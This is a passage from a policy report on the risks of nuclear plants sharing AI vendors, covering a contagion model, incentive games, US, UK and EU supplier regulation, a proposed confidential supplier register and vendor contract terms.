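In the 20-plant example, a compromise stays at one vendor. Leytes (2026), in *Cyber-Financial Contagion*, modelled how one might spread to other vendors and then cause losses at banks. A program generated the synthetic data, which consist of 60 AI vendors, 220 banks, about 2,500 service links between them and 1,400 debts between banks. Leytes warns against reading any number in the paper as a forecast for a real institution. He works for NICE Actimize, which sells software for detecting financial crime.

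The simulation starts with one compromised vendor and runs for up to 30 days. Each day, the compromise has a 10 percent chance of spreading to each other vendor that serves at least one of the same banks. A compromised vendor has an 18 percent chance of recovering each day, and once it recovers it can't be compromised again. While it remains compromised, it can impair the banks it serves, especially those that depend heavily on AI. A badly impaired bank passes losses to banks financially tied to it, and some of those may default.

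Leytes gave each vendor a criticality score and compared vendors from the top, middle and bottom of the range in 150 runs. On average, a compromise that began at a top-tier vendor spread to 43 vendors, impaired 128 banks at its peak and caused a loss of $1,612 billion. For a mid-tier vendor, the figures were 22 vendors, 71 banks and $194 billion. The top-tier loss was 8.3 times as high, although criticality was only 3.1 times as high. Leytes concludes that supervisors shouldn't assume damage rises in proportion to a vendor's criticality score.

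That conclusion is reasonable for banks, but most of the extra loss behind the 8.3 seems to arise after the AI failure, as banks pass financial trouble to each other. The number of impaired banks was only 1.8 times higher for the top tier, while defaults were almost six times higher. Nuclear plants don't lend each other money, so this link has no direct counterpart, and the closest equivalent is the electricity grid. If several plants stopped at once, they would strain the grid, which plants rely on for outside power, although they have backup generators. Bank runs, which Leytes adds in one variation, have no nuclear counterpart either.

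The link from a vendor to its customers does have a close counterpart in the nuclear sector, because one vendor can serve many plants. Recovery time has one too. When top-tier vendors took twice as long to repair their systems, the mean loss rose from $1,612 billion to $2,342 billion. The dollar figures don't apply to nuclear plants, but a nuclear vendor that took longer to remove an intruder would also give the intruder more time to reach its customers.

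The spread between vendors is the most doubtful part of the model. Under its daily rates, a compromised vendor has about a 40 percent chance of passing the compromise to any particular vendor with which it shares a customer. Constellation, for example, has used products from both Atomic Canyon and Blue Wave AI Labs, so the model would give a compromise at one roughly a 40 percent chance of spreading to the other. That seems far too high, because having the same customer doesn't connect two companies' computers. Leytes concedes that real spread would depend on shared code and identity systems, such as a common login service. A nuclear version of the model should link vendors only where they share code or systems of that kind.

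In another test, compromising ten randomly chosen low-criticality vendors impaired about 27 banks at the peak, roughly a fifth as many as compromising one top-tier vendor. Leytes takes this as evidence that concentration matters more than the number of vendors. But the program that generated the data gave more critical vendors more customers, so the result mostly follows from that assumption. The model also treats outages, tampering and data theft alike, which would be a serious flaw for nuclear plants, where a stolen drawing and a wrong maintenance instruction call for very different responses.

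The model is more useful for identifying what to measure than for providing numbers. To build a nuclear version, an operator group would need to know which plants use which vendors, what the vendors share and how quickly each can recover.

### Why each operator may spend too little

These calculations treat the chance of a compromise as fixed, but operators can reduce it by spending money. Some of the benefit goes to operators who didn't pay. In *Interdependent Security*, Kunreuther and Heal (2002) analyse this problem using the example of airline baggage screening. An airline that screens its own bags can still lose a plane to a bomb in an unscreened bag transferred from another airline.

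Two operators that use the same AI vendor could be in a similar position. Suppose each can pay 185 to secure its own connection to the vendor. An operator that doesn't pay has a 20 percent chance of an intrusion that costs it 1,000. There is also a 10 percent chance that an intruder gets in through the unsecured operator and reaches the other one through the vendor, costing the second operator 1,000. An operator can suffer the loss only once. The table gives each operator's expected cost, using Kunreuther and Heal's numbers.

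| | Operator B pays | Operator B doesn't pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Operator A pays** | A: 185, B: 185 | A: 285, B: 200 |
| **Operator A doesn't pay** | A: 200, B: 285 | A: 280, B: 280 |

If both pay, each spends 185 and has no further risk. If only A pays, it spends 185 and still faces an expected loss of 100 from B's weakness, for a total of 285. B then has an expected loss of 200, all from its own weakness. If neither pays, each expects to lose 200 through its own weakness and another 80 through the other's. The 80 is lower than 100 because it counts only the 80 percent of cases in which the operator hasn't already suffered the loss.

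If A expects B to pay, A should pay too, because 185 is less than 200. If A expects B not to pay, A should not pay either, because 280 is less than 285. There are therefore two Nash equilibria, outcomes in which neither operator can do better by changing its decision alone. In the first, both pay, and in the second, neither does. Both operators prefer the first, but they can get stuck in the second just because each doubts that the other will pay.

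If protection costs less than 180, each operator would pay for it whatever the other did. Between 180 and 200 there are two stable outcomes. Above 200 neither would pay. Between 200 and 280 both would be better off if both paid, but a promise to pay isn't enough, because each operator would save money by breaking it.

#### More operators

The problem gets much worse as the number of operators grows if one intrusion can reach all of them. An airline bomb explodes only once, so each unscreened bag threatens a single plane, but an intruder who gets into one computer on a network may reach all the others. Kunreuther and Heal show that on such a network, the most an operator would pay for security if it expected nobody else to pay falls towards zero as the network grows.

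A shared AI vendor is more like the computer network. With 20 operators and the same probabilities as before, an operator that expected the other 19 not to pay for protection would spend at most 27 on its own, compared with 180 when there was only one other operator, because it would be exposed through the others almost regardless of what it did. Each operator's expected cost would be about 892 if nobody paid for protection and 185 if everybody did. The effect would be weaker if the vendor separated its tenants well, because 10 percent would then probably be much too high an estimate of the chance that one operator's weakness harms another.

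The game assumes fixed probabilities, but Kunreuther and Heal acknowledge that terrorists might respond to new security measures. If one operator secures its connection, an attacker may try a less careful operator instead. In that case, the first operator's spending makes the others less safe.

Other spending has the opposite incentive problem. If one operator pays for a thorough examination of the shared vendor, every customer benefits and a second examination is worth less, so each operator may wait for someone else to go first. Kunreuther and Heal describe something similar with vaccination, where people have less reason to get vaccinated if everyone around them already is.

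Real operators also differ in size, which may help. *You Only Die Once* (Heal and Kunreuther, 2003) extends the analysis to unequal participants and works out when investment by a few can lead the rest to invest. An operator like Constellation has more to lose than the owner of a single plant and can spread the cost of protection over more sites. If it secured its own connections first, smaller operators would face less risk from others and benefit more from their own spending on protection.

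An industry association could also coordinate the decision. Kunreuther and Heal suggest that the airlines' association could require its members to screen bags, and that members could refuse transfers from airlines that didn't. Nuclear operators already have such an association, INPO, which could make secure connections a condition of using NIVA.

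## What regulators require of nuclear suppliers

When each operator waits for the others to pay for protection, a regulator can make all of them pay. The most useful rules for a shared AI vendor would bind the vendor directly, cover its cloud host and model developer, and make it possible to see how many facilities depend on the same company. Most nuclear security rules do none of this. They bind the operator, which must pass the requirements on to its suppliers through contracts.

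### International rules and guidance

The main binding treaty is the Convention on the Physical Protection of Nuclear Material. It originally dealt mostly with nuclear material in international transport, but an amendment that took effect in 2016 extended it to civil nuclear facilities and to material within a country. States that have joined the amended treaty must turn it into national law, so it creates no direct duty for an operator or an AI vendor.

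The amendment lists twelve principles, which states must apply as far as is reasonable and practicable. One is that states should base protection on their current evaluation of the threat, which gives a government a reason to act if it thinks intruders are likely to target AI vendors. Another is the graded approach, which sets stricter requirements where the consequences would be worse. It would justify stricter rules for an AI tool that helps plan fuel reloads than for one that searches public regulations. Under the confidentiality principle, states should protect information whose disclosure could weaken a facility's physical protection. This would cover a plant's security plans, but probably not most of its maintenance records.

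The treaty doesn't mention computers, but its definition of sabotage is broad enough to include a cyberattack that could release radiation, though not theft of documents or a harmless shutdown. The treaty also gives licence holders prime responsibility for protection, which helps explain why national rules concentrate on operators.

The IAEA's computer security guidance, including the 2021 document with the five security levels, is not binding unless a state writes it into law or accepts it in an agreement with another state. US nuclear cooperation agreements, for example, commonly make the IAEA's recommendations on physical protection a minimum standard.

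The IAEA's *Computer Security Approaches to Reduce Cyber Risks in the Nuclear Supply Chain*, published in December 2022, deals with suppliers most directly but has even less authority. It is outside the agency's official guidance series and gives the views of its contributors, experts from eight countries who included Eggers. It covers a purchase from specification to use and correction, with stricter requirements for items whose compromise would do more harm. The contributors also recognise that nuclear facilities depend on several tiers of suppliers around the world. ChatGPT had come out only weeks before, so they presumably had ordinary digital equipment in mind.

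The IAEA has since launched a research project to develop ways of finding weaknesses in nuclear AI systems, protecting them and testing their security, according to Digital Watch's *IAEA launches initiative to protect AI in nuclear facilities*. Research organisations had until 30 November 2025 to submit proposals. Such projects usually take several years, and their findings are not binding.

The Canadian, British and American nuclear regulators published a joint paper, *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications*, in September 2024. The paper, which has no legal force, advises more caution when an AI system has more autonomy or when its failure would have worse consequences. This is sensible advice for assessing one system at one plant, but a tool whose failure would have minor consequences at one plant could cause a serious problem if it failed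 at 60 plants together.

### United States

The main American rule, 10 CFR 73.54 (2009), requires operators of nuclear power plants to protect the digital systems they use for safety, security and emergency preparedness, along with any support systems whose compromise would harm those functions. The NRC approves each plant's cybersecurity plan and inspects the plant for compliance. The rule doesn't apply to research reactors or fuel factories.

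Whether the rule covers an AI tool depends on what the tool can affect. The rule normally doesn't cover a document assistant on the business network, which is why Slider and Voelsing could tell the NRC that many uses of AI fell outside its requirements. The rule would cover software that ran on a protected system, whether or not it used AI.

The NRC's Regulatory Guide 5.71 describes one acceptable way to comply, but nearly all operators follow a similar industry template instead. Both include supply chain measures, such as checking vendors and using trusted delivery routes. Operators must carry out any of these measures that are in their approved plans. Suppliers have no duty to the NRC under this rule, and operators can bind them only by contract.

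#### Rules that do bind suppliers

Some other American rules apply directly to suppliers. Anyone who receives Safeguards Information, a legal category that includes details of a plant's guards and alarms, has to protect it, with or without an NRC licence. A cloud host that received it would have the same duty as the AI vendor. Holders also can't put Safeguards Information on a computer connected to a network that unauthorised people can use, which effectively rules out ordinary hosted AI tools.

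Export controls bind vendors too. Case Lackner and Zarka warn that AI systems may process export-controlled data even if a plant uses them only on the business side. US rules restrict the transfer of nuclear technology to foreigners, including a vendor's own foreign employees. These rules control who may see the data but don't set a general standard for protecting it from theft.

The closest American precedent for overseeing shared suppliers is 10 CFR Part 21, which requires companies that supply "basic components" to report defects that could create a substantial safety hazard. Basic components are parts and related services on which a reactor's safety depends. The NRC inspects these companies directly and publishes the defect reports, so if a manufacturer has sold the same faulty relay to ten plants, all ten can find out.

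A document search tool is not a basic component. An AI tool that did safety calculations for a reactor might be one, and the NRC could then inspect its vendor. Even then, Part 21 would not cover a theft of plant documents, because stolen documents are not a defect in a component. But Part 21 does show that the NRC can deal with suppliers directly when Congress has given it the authority.

#### The 2026 proposal

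In June 2026 the NRC proposed replacing what it called "decades-old prescriptive requirements" for security with a performance-based framework, in which operators must achieve a required result but have more freedom in how they do so. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *US Nuclear Power Plant Vulnerability to Terrorism Exacerbated by Sweeping Proposed Changes* (2026) objects that the proposal would let owners greatly weaken their protection against terrorist attacks to save money.

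That dispute is mostly about attacks on the plants themselves. A performance-based rule could improve or weaken oversight of AI vendors. It might lead the NRC to ask an operator to show that a compromised vendor could not harm the plant, which would be a better test than a checklist. But it might also let the operator drop specific checks on vendors it considers unimportant, and the operator would judge importance by its own plant, not by how many others use the same vendor.

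The proposal is part of an overhaul that President Trump ordered in May 2025. *NRC provides timeline update on rules, meeting EO deadline* (Nuclear News, 2026) reported in March that the NRC expected to meet the order's deadline of 23 November. On 28 October, *Rule to Streamline Licensing for Reactor Designs OK'd* (Hale, 2026) described a licensing rule as the first major change to reactor regulations finalised under the order, so the security proposal was apparently not yet final. Federal rules normally take effect at least 30 days after publication, so the 2009 rule very probably still applied in early December, even if the NRC had met its deadline.

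### United Kingdom

Britain regulates nuclear sites separately from most other essential services. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) enforces the Nuclear Industries Security Regulations 2003, under powers that ministers transferred to it through *The Energy Act 2013 (Office for Nuclear Regulation)* (2014). A site operator needs an ONR-approved security plan. Under its assessment principles, the ONR also expects the operator to manage the security of the operator's supply chain.

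The 2003 regulations also apply to contractors that hold sensitive nuclear information in their own offices. As with Safeguards Information in the United States, suppliers at any tier must protect the information they hold. The ONR can therefore deal directly with some suppliers, and it presumably knows which of them serve several sites. But the legal definition covers only information that needs protection for national security or that concerns uranium enrichment, so an AI vendor with a plant's ordinary maintenance records might not hold any sensitive nuclear information.

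The rules for other essential services mostly don't cover nuclear power. *The Network and Information Systems Regulations 2018* (2018), known as the NIS Regulations, apply to an electricity company in Great Britain if it supplies more than 250,000 customers, or if it both supplies and generates electricity and has at least 2 gigawatts of capacity. Nuclear generators don't count towards the capacity threshold. A large energy company may therefore have to follow the NIS Regulations in its supply business while the ONR regulates its nuclear stations.

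#### The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill

According to DSIT (2025), the government introduced a bill on 12 November 2025 that would extend the NIS Regulations to more technology suppliers. The bill was not yet law in early December 2026. Business Quarter's *Cyber notification rules raise communications challenges* (2026) reports that the House of Commons considered the House of Lords' changes on 24 November and the Lords were due to return to the bill on 7 December.

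The Cyber Security and Resilience Bill would cover data centres above a certain size and managed service providers, which run or support customers' computer systems. It would also require providers to tell customers about incidents that had probably harmed them. Westminster Brief's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* reports that a government minister told the Lords that managed service providers have deep access to customers' systems. An AI vendor that maintains a tool inside a plant's network might well count as one. But the bill covers only large and medium providers, and nuclear AI start-ups could be too small.

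Regulators could also designate individual companies as critical suppliers. According to Foot Anstey's *Cyber Security & Resilience Bill*, a company would qualify only if disruption would probably have a significant effect on the economy or everyday life. The law firm cites the government's examples of a supplier of diagnostics to hospitals and a supplier of chemicals to a water company. A designated supplier would have its own legal duty to manage cyber risks.

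Mondaq's *Major changes to UK cyber legislation* notes that regulators could designate companies that supply digital and managed service providers, as well as those that supply essential services. That would include some lower-tier suppliers, such as a company that a cloud host depends on. Regulators probably could not designate an AI vendor on the basis of its nuclear customers alone, because nuclear generators are mostly outside the NIS Regulations. The vendor would also need customers that the regulations cover.

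UK Parliament's *Running List of All Amendments in Grand Committee* (2026) includes amendments proposed by members of the Lords that would have closed some of these gaps. Baroness Kidron proposed adding AI products to the digital services that the bill covers, and letting officials bring a small provider under the bill if its risk was out of proportion to its size. Lord Clement-Jones wanted to exclude software support that involves no continuing administrative access to a customer's systems. Under his version, whether the law applied to an AI vendor could depend on whether the vendor had a standing login.

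Lord Ravensdale's amendment comes closest to addressing the problem of shared suppliers. It would require a regulator deciding whether to designate a supplier to consider how many operators relied on it and how easily they could replace it. It would also stop a regulator from designating a company only because it supplied a single operator. That would work badly for nuclear power, because EDF runs all of Britain's working nuclear power stations, and a vendor whose tool was used at all of them could still look like a supplier with one customer. A nuclear version would have to count the facilities that relied on a supplier.

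All of these amendments were proposals as of 26 August, and the Lords may not have accepted them. In October, the government tabled its own amendment on AI. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that it was meant to help officials learn how AI security incidents happen, and that further regulations and consultation would follow.

#### Powers over high-risk vendors

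On 24 August 2026 the government proposed amendments to the bill that would let a minister order a company to stop buying from a technology vendor, to restrict its use of the vendor's products, or to remove equipment already installed (Martin, 2026, *UK government seeks powers to secretly block risky tech suppliers*). The Lords are due to consider the amendments in September. The power would apply where a vendor posed a risk to national security, for example because of ties to a hostile state. It is adapted from the power Britain used to remove equipment made by the Chinese company Huawei from its 5G networks.

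Nuclear operators could come under this power even though they are mostly outside the NIS Regulations. DCMS's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026), a government memorandum on the amendments, explains that ministers could add any company whose activity is essential to the economy or daily life, or on which such an activity depends. Its example is companies that already follow other cybersecurity rules that don't include powers of direction. The memorandum doesn't mention nuclear power. Ministers could also add an AI vendor and then order it to stop using a particular cloud host or model developer.

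Companies could refer a planned purchase to the government voluntarily, and ministers could later make referral compulsory for some purchases. Compulsory referral would show the government when several operators were about to buy from the same vendor. None of this would start as soon as the bill passed, because DCMS says ministers won't use the power until further regulations set a timetable for decisions.

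Secrecy is a larger weakness for facilities that share a vendor. The government would normally announce that it had given a company an order, but it would not have to name the vendor, and it could forbid the company to discuss the order. Martin adds that the government would not have to send the vendor a copy. Suppose a minister ordered one nuclear operator to remove an AI tool that four others also used. The first operator might not be allowed to warn the others, so their safety would depend on officials knowing that they used the tool and ordering them to remove it too. There may be good reasons for the secrecy, such as protecting an intelligence source, but the system would work much better if the government already had a list of each vendor's customers.

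### European Union

European rules are more likely than American or British ones to cover office AI tools. The NIS2 directive, which member states had to turn into national law by October 2024, applies to companies that generate electricity from nuclear power. Its security requirements cover the systems a company uses for its operations or to provide its services, which generally include the business network. But a member state may treat some nuclear activities as a matter of national security and regulate them itself. Several states also missed the deadline, so the rules for a particular plant depend on its country.

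NIS2 requires operators to consider the security of their direct suppliers. It also applies directly to many cloud hosts, data centres and managed service providers, generally those that are at least medium-sized. A hosted AI tool can count as a cloud service, so the directive probably covers some AI vendors too. EU bodies and member states can jointly assess the risks of a critical supply chain, but NIS2 doesn't require operators to report all their technology suppliers to a central register.

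The Cyber Resilience Act regulates products rather than organisations. It applies to manufacturers that sell software or connected devices in the EU, wherever they are based, and has no general exemption for products sold to nuclear plants. It would normally cover an AI search tool that a plant installs on site. It mostly wouldn't cover a tool that customers use only as a hosted service, although online processing that a product needs to work counts as part of the product.

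The act is taking effect in stages. Woollacott (2026) reports in *Cyber Resilience Act* that manufacturers' duties to report vulnerabilities and security incidents began in September 2026. The main security requirements follow in December 2027. Manufacturers will then have to check third-party components and keep a software bill of materials. The bill must list at least the top-level components, so components nested inside those can be left off.

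The act lets authorities look for shared dependence by collecting bills of materials for a category of product and working out which components the EU relies on most. That could reveal, for instance, that several competing AI tools use the same connector program. It wouldn't show which nuclear plants use those tools, because bills of materials don't name customers.

The position in early December 2026 was as follows.

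| Rules | Legal status | Bind an AI vendor? | Reach lower-tier suppliers? | Show which facilities share a supplier? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amended convention | In force; binds states | No | No | No |
| IAEA computer security guidance | Advisory | No | As advice | No |
| US 10 CFR 73.54 | In force; changes proposed | No | Through contracts | No |
| UK nuclear security regulations, 2003 | In force | If it holds sensitive nuclear information | If they hold it | Partly, through the ONR's own knowledge |
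| UK Cyber Security and Resilience Bill | Not yet law | Some, depending on size, service and customers | Some | Not for nuclear sites as such |
| EU NIS2 | In force through national laws | Many cloud and managed services | Many cloud hosts | Only through special assessments |
| EU Cyber Resilience Act | Partly in force | If it sells software products in the EU | Through checks on components | Shared components, but not customers |

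### What financial regulators do

Financial regulators faced the same problem earlier, when thousands of banks and insurers moved their computing to a few cloud hosts. Since January 2025, the EU's Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) has required every covered financial firm to keep a register of its technology service contracts and make it available to regulators. For services that support important functions, the register must include relevant subcontractors as well as the direct supplier.

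Three EU financial authorities use these registers to decide which suppliers are critical. They consider how much damage a supplier's failure would do, how important its customers are, how far those customers depend on it for critical functions, and how hard it would be to replace. Suppliers that they formally designate as critical come under direct oversight. In November 2025 the authorities published their first list, which named 19 companies, including Amazon Web Services, Google Cloud and Microsoft. None of the 19 is mainly a developer of AI models.

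An overseer can demand documents from a designated supplier, inspect its premises and recommend changes. A supplier that refuses to cooperate with an investigation can face a daily penalty of up to 1 percent of its average daily worldwide turnover, for up to six months. The recommendations are not binding, but if a supplier ignores them, national regulators can, as a last resort, make financial firms stop using the service. Regulators seem unlikely to do this quickly with a large cloud host.

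The system is too new for anyone to know whether it prevents failures, but the registers have proved hard to fill in. In a 2024 trial with about 1,000 firms, only 6.5 percent of the registers passed every data quality check. Many of the others had only a few errors, but even a small one, such as two spellings of a supplier's name, can hide that two firms depend on the same company.

Britain has a similar law but moved more slowly. The Treasury can designate a supplier if its failure could threaten the stability of the financial system or confidence in it. The financial regulators can then make rules for the supplier, investigate it and give it orders. Those rules took effect in January 2025. A year later the Treasury had designated nobody, so the rules applied to no supplier, and a parliamentary committee urged it to designate the critical AI and cloud providers by the end of 2026.

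The United States has had a narrower version since the 1960s. Federal bank regulators can examine a company that performs certain services for a bank much as if the bank performed them itself. An American version for nuclear suppliers would therefore have a domestic precedent.

### A register of shared nuclear suppliers

A nuclear regulator could start with a confidential register in which each operator lists its AI tools, the facilities that use them, and the cloud host, model developer and other important suppliers behind each tool. Operators would also record whether each tool is hosted or runs on site, and what kinds of records it can access. The regulator would need that last item to distinguish a vendor that might leak plant data from one whose customers search only public regulations.

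The regulator could see shared suppliers that no operator can. Two operators may each have promised a vendor not to reveal which cloud host it uses, so they can't tell each other, but both could tell the regulator. The regulator could then calculate the effective number of suppliers at each tier from each supplier's actual share. If a model developer announced a compromise, the regulator could also find the affected plants in minutes.

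Such a register would be small. If each of the 55 US plants listed ten AI tools and suppliers, it would have 550 entries, many of them identical because one operator often runs several plants. The DORA trial suggests that keeping the entries accurate would be harder. The regulator would need one agreed name for every company, and it would have to require operators to report changes, because a vendor can switch to a different model between annual reports. The register would still omit public chatbots that staff use without permission.

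#### Direct inspection

An inspector could check things that a register can't show, such as how a vendor separates its tenants, where it keeps its customers' tokens and who can change its build system. One good inspection could replace 20 superficial ones by individual operators, each of which may lack the bargaining power to see any of this and has little reason to pay for an examination that benefits 19 others.

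It would also leave every customer relying on the same mistaken assurance if the inspector missed a flaw. Some customers would probably cut back their own checks because the vendor had passed. The regulator could reduce this danger by telling customers what it had and hadn't examined, instead of reporting only a pass.

Nuclear regulators may not have the staff to inspect AI vendors. Many of the NRC's cybersecurity inspectors are new to the job, and they specialise in plants, not in how companies train AI models. Inspections would also cost money, and a fee that Microsoft could easily afford might burden a start-up. If the cost drove small vendors out of the nuclear market, each remaining vendor would supply more plants.

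#### Jurisdiction

National borders limit both ideas. The ONR can't enter the offices of an American start-up, and the NRC has no general power over a data centre in Canada. DORA deals with this by requiring designated suppliers from outside the EU to set up an EU subsidiary. Large technology companies accept that because banks and insurers spend so much with them. Nuclear operators account for a tiny share of a cloud host's business, so a host facing the same demand from a nuclear regulator might stop serving nuclear customers.

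Cooperation between regulators is more realistic. Nuclear regulators have for years jointly inspected some companies that make reactor parts, with support from the OECD's Nuclear Energy Agency. They could do the same with an AI vendor, led by the vendor's home regulator. For the biggest cloud hosts, they could ask financial overseers to share their findings, although those are confidential and concern services to financial firms. Nuclear regulators' own inspectors would be more useful at specialised nuclear vendors, which financial regulators have no reason to inspect.

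#### A list that attackers would want

An intruder could use a register to see which vendor to attack to reach the most plants. Some of that information is already public, because vendors such as Nuclearn advertise how many reactors use their products. The most valuable details to an attacker would be the lower-tier suppliers and the records each tool can reach, which are mostly not public.

The regulator could keep the register on a computer with no network connection and leave out anything that would help with a break-in, such as software settings or login arrangements. It could also replace plant names with codes and store the key separately, so a thief who took the main list would learn that one vendor served 14 plants, but not which ones. Regulators in different countries could share only the totals for each supplier and contact each other when they needed more. These measures would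 slow an emergency search a little, and they wouldn't stop a dishonest official with access to both the list and the key.

The case for a register of suppliers seems strong. Without one, a regulator that hears of a compromised AI vendor has to telephone every operator and hope that each knows what its own suppliers use. The register would be small and would add fairly little to what regulators have to protect, since they already hold far more dangerous documents, including plants' security plans. Routine inspections are harder to justify while most AI tools only search documents, but that would change quickly if one vendor's software began to advise on equipment at dozens of plants. A regulator would need the register to notice that this had happened.

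## Contract terms and joint audits

Nuclear regulators mostly don't oversee AI vendors directly, so operators must rely on contracts for much of their protection. A contract can leave an intruder with less to steal and fewer ways into a plant, though it can't stop the intruder. It works best where the operator can check that the vendor is complying, which is much easier for some terms than for others.

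### Official advice

The most relevant official advice is CISA's *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), which nine security agencies from seven countries co-wrote. Operational technology means the computers and devices, such as plant control systems, that monitor or control physical equipment. The agencies advise operators to learn how AI can fail, consider whether a simpler technology would do the job, test AI before relying on it and keep a way to work without it. They write that large language models "almost certainly should not be used to make safety decisions" for operational technology.

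The guidance is voluntary, and most AI tools at nuclear plants run on the business network instead. But its vendor requirements apply equally well to a document assistant.

Governments have also drafted terms for their own AI purchases. In March 2025, a group of European public buyers, supported by the European Commission, published updated model clauses. There is a full version for high-risk AI and a lighter one for other AI. In the United States, White House memorandum M-25-22, issued in April 2025, sets out what federal agencies are to include in AI contracts. Private nuclear operators don't have to follow either document, but they can copy the terms into their own contracts.

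The IAEA's 2022 publication on the nuclear supply chain includes sample contract terms and deals with contracts at the planning stage, before the operator asks for bids. This timing makes sense because an operator has the most bargaining power before it chooses a vendor.

### Terms about plant data

A **permitted use and deletion** term limits what the vendor may do with plant documents and sets a date for deleting them. This reduces what a thief can take from the vendor or its cloud host. An operator can test deletion by uploading a harmless document that contains an unusual phrase, asking the vendor to delete it, and then searching for the phrase. The test covers the search index but not logs or backups. For those, the operator has to hire an auditor or trust the vendor.

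Even an honest vendor may be unable to delete a customer's data. In May 2025 a US court ordered OpenAI to keep chat logs it would normally have deleted, because they might be evidence in a copyright case brought by the New York Times. The order also covered logs from many companies that used OpenAI's models in their own products. CISA similarly warns that a foreign vendor may have to obey its own government even when that conflicts with the customer's interests.

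A **no-training** term keeps one plant's information out of a model that other customers use. M-25-22 tells agencies to bar vendors from training public or commercial models on non-public data without explicit consent. CISA says that readings such as temperatures and pressures, which normally lose their value quickly, may remain in a model for much longer.

A ban on training models with the operator's documents is among the hardest terms to check. The operator could test whether the model completes an unusual phrase from its documents, but models rarely memorise text that appears only once in their training data, so a failure to complete the phrase is weak evidence that the vendor complied. Auditors would do better to inspect the vendor's records of its training data. The contract may also be loosely worded, forbidding "training" but letting the vendor use documents to "improve the service",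 which could amount to the same thing.

**Tenant separation** stops a stolen login or a programming error from exposing several plants at once. The contract should name the method, such as a separate database and encryption key for each customer, because a vendor can call almost any arrangement "isolated". A tester with two trial accounts can try to read one account's documents from the other. The separation may still fail in places the tester can't see, such as shared logs, or after a software change.

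### Least access

A **least-access** term limits which systems the vendor can enter and what it can do there, so a stolen token gives an attacker less access. CISA recommends that operators send selected data to the AI tool instead of giving the tool permanent access to their systems.

Operators can check limits on a vendor's access better than most contract terms, because their own administrators can see the vendor's permissions. CISA also suggests tracking which data leaves, from which machine and under whose account. The usual failure is probably a temporary permission that nobody removes. For example, a vendor's engineer who was given wider access to fix a fault might still have it two years later.

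### Lower-tier suppliers

If a vendor discloses its lower-tier suppliers, an operator that hears of a break-in at one of them can tell that it may be affected, though disclosure doesn't block an attack. CISA advises operators to ask where the vendor hosts the AI models in its product. An auditor can check the answer against the vendor's bills, since a vendor that rents a model or a server normally pays for it every month. Many supplier lists include only the vendor's direct suppliers, though, and go out of date when the vendor switches to a cheaper model.

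A clause on this could read:

> The Vendor shall give the Operator a list of every company that receives Plant Data or can alter the Product, and 60 days' notice before changing the list. The Operator may reject a change and end the contract without charge. If the Vendor suspects that it or any listed company has been compromised, the Vendor shall tell the Operator within 24 hours, even without evidence that the Operator was affected. The Operator may pass the notice to its regulator and to other operators that use the Product.

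The phrase "Receives Plant Data" covers a model developer that processes the plant's questions without storing them. "Can alter the Product" covers companies that never see a document, such as the host of the vendor's program code.

The 60-day notice period gives the operator time to examine a new supplier. It could delay a vendor that needs to leave a compromised cloud host quickly, so the parties might add an exception for emergencies. The contract lets the operator leave because a small vendor can't realistically keep an old version running for one unhappy customer.

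The 24-hour notice period starts when the vendor suspects a compromise, because confirming one can take weeks. The vendor must give notice even without evidence of harm because early assurances can be wrong, as Salesloft's were.

The last sentence matters most for joint exposure because software contracts often treat incident notices as confidential, so one plant might not be allowed to warn another. A vendor would probably resist this sentence most, since a false alarm could reach all its customers within a day.

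### Terms about the software

A bill of materials with provenance records helps an operator find a tampered component before it does more damage. If the tool runs on site, the operator can scan the program and compare the result with the bill of materials. If the tool is hosted, the operator has to rely on the vendor or an auditor.

The bill of materials may also contain less information than the operator expects. CISA notes that the minimum contents are the same for AI as for other software, so a vendor could meet them without listing the model's training data. The contract should therefore ask the vendor to list that data too. The operator also needs someone to read the bill of materials when a warning comes out.

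**Control over updates** lets operators stage releases, so that a tampered version doesn't reach every plant on the same day. M-25-22 suggests requiring notice before a vendor adds new AI features, and CISA wants the operator to decide when AI features are on or off. An operator can record the fingerprint of an on-site program and check whether it changes. With a hosted tool, the operator can only repeat the same questions and compare the answers, which is a rough test because a model's answers vary even when the model hasn't changed.

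The vendor may be unable to keep this promise. Model developers retire old models on their own schedule, so a vendor that rents its model may have to move every customer to a new one by a fixed date.

### Audits, incidents and leaving

**Audit rights** let the operator check terms that it can't test from outside, such as limits on who can change the vendor's build system. CISA advises operators to carry out regular security audits or obtain proof that the vendor has had them. Vendors generally prefer the second option and offer a certificate or an accountant's report. The operator should check what the certificate covers, because it may include the vendor's offices and email but not the product. The right to audit also normally doesn't extend to the vendor's suppliers. A big cloud host, for example, will give most customers a standard report instead of letting them do their own audit.

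**Incident notice** gives operators time to cancel tokens or stop using a tool before an intruder reaches them. CISA wants vendors to report ordinary security flaws and any signs that their AI can give improper advice. This is useful because the first sign of a tampered model may be a run of strange answers. A yearly drill can show operators whether the vendor has the right phone numbers, but not whether it is hiding a real incident.

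An **exit** term lets an operator leave a compromised vendor without losing its work. The vendor promises to return the plant's documents, and ideally users' notes and corrections, in a format that other software can read. The operator can test this by exporting a sample and loading it into another tool. Otherwise, it may discover during an emergency that the documents come back as a huge number of files with meaningless names. A bankrupt vendor may not return anything, so the operator should keep the originals.

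### Why one operator may not get these terms

Nuclear operators are small customers for a company like Microsoft or OpenAI, which sells to millions of people on standard terms. The operators' AI vendors are often small customers of their own suppliers, too. If a cloud host tells a start-up about incidents within 72 hours, the start-up can't safely promise to tell its own customers about those incidents within 24 hours.

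An operator may have much more influence over a specialised nuclear vendor. Constellation could probably get terms that the owner of a single plant couldn't. Suppose separate databases would cost a vendor $300,000 to build and each plant pays the vendor $100,000 a year. The vendor would have little reason to build them for one plant, but it might agree to if 12 plants, together paying $1.2 million a year, asked for them.

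Joint purchasing could let buyers set contract terms for several plants at once. The competition for NIVA gave the three industry bodies a chance to do this for every plant that might use it. They don't appear to have published the contract, so it is unclear how far they did.

Buying together also puts more plants on the same product. Operators could avoid this by agreeing on common terms but choosing their own vendors. Vendors would also find one set of terms cheaper to meet than a dozen. The operators would need legal advice, because competition law limits how far buyers may act together, especially if they agree to refuse a supplier.

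#### The British working group

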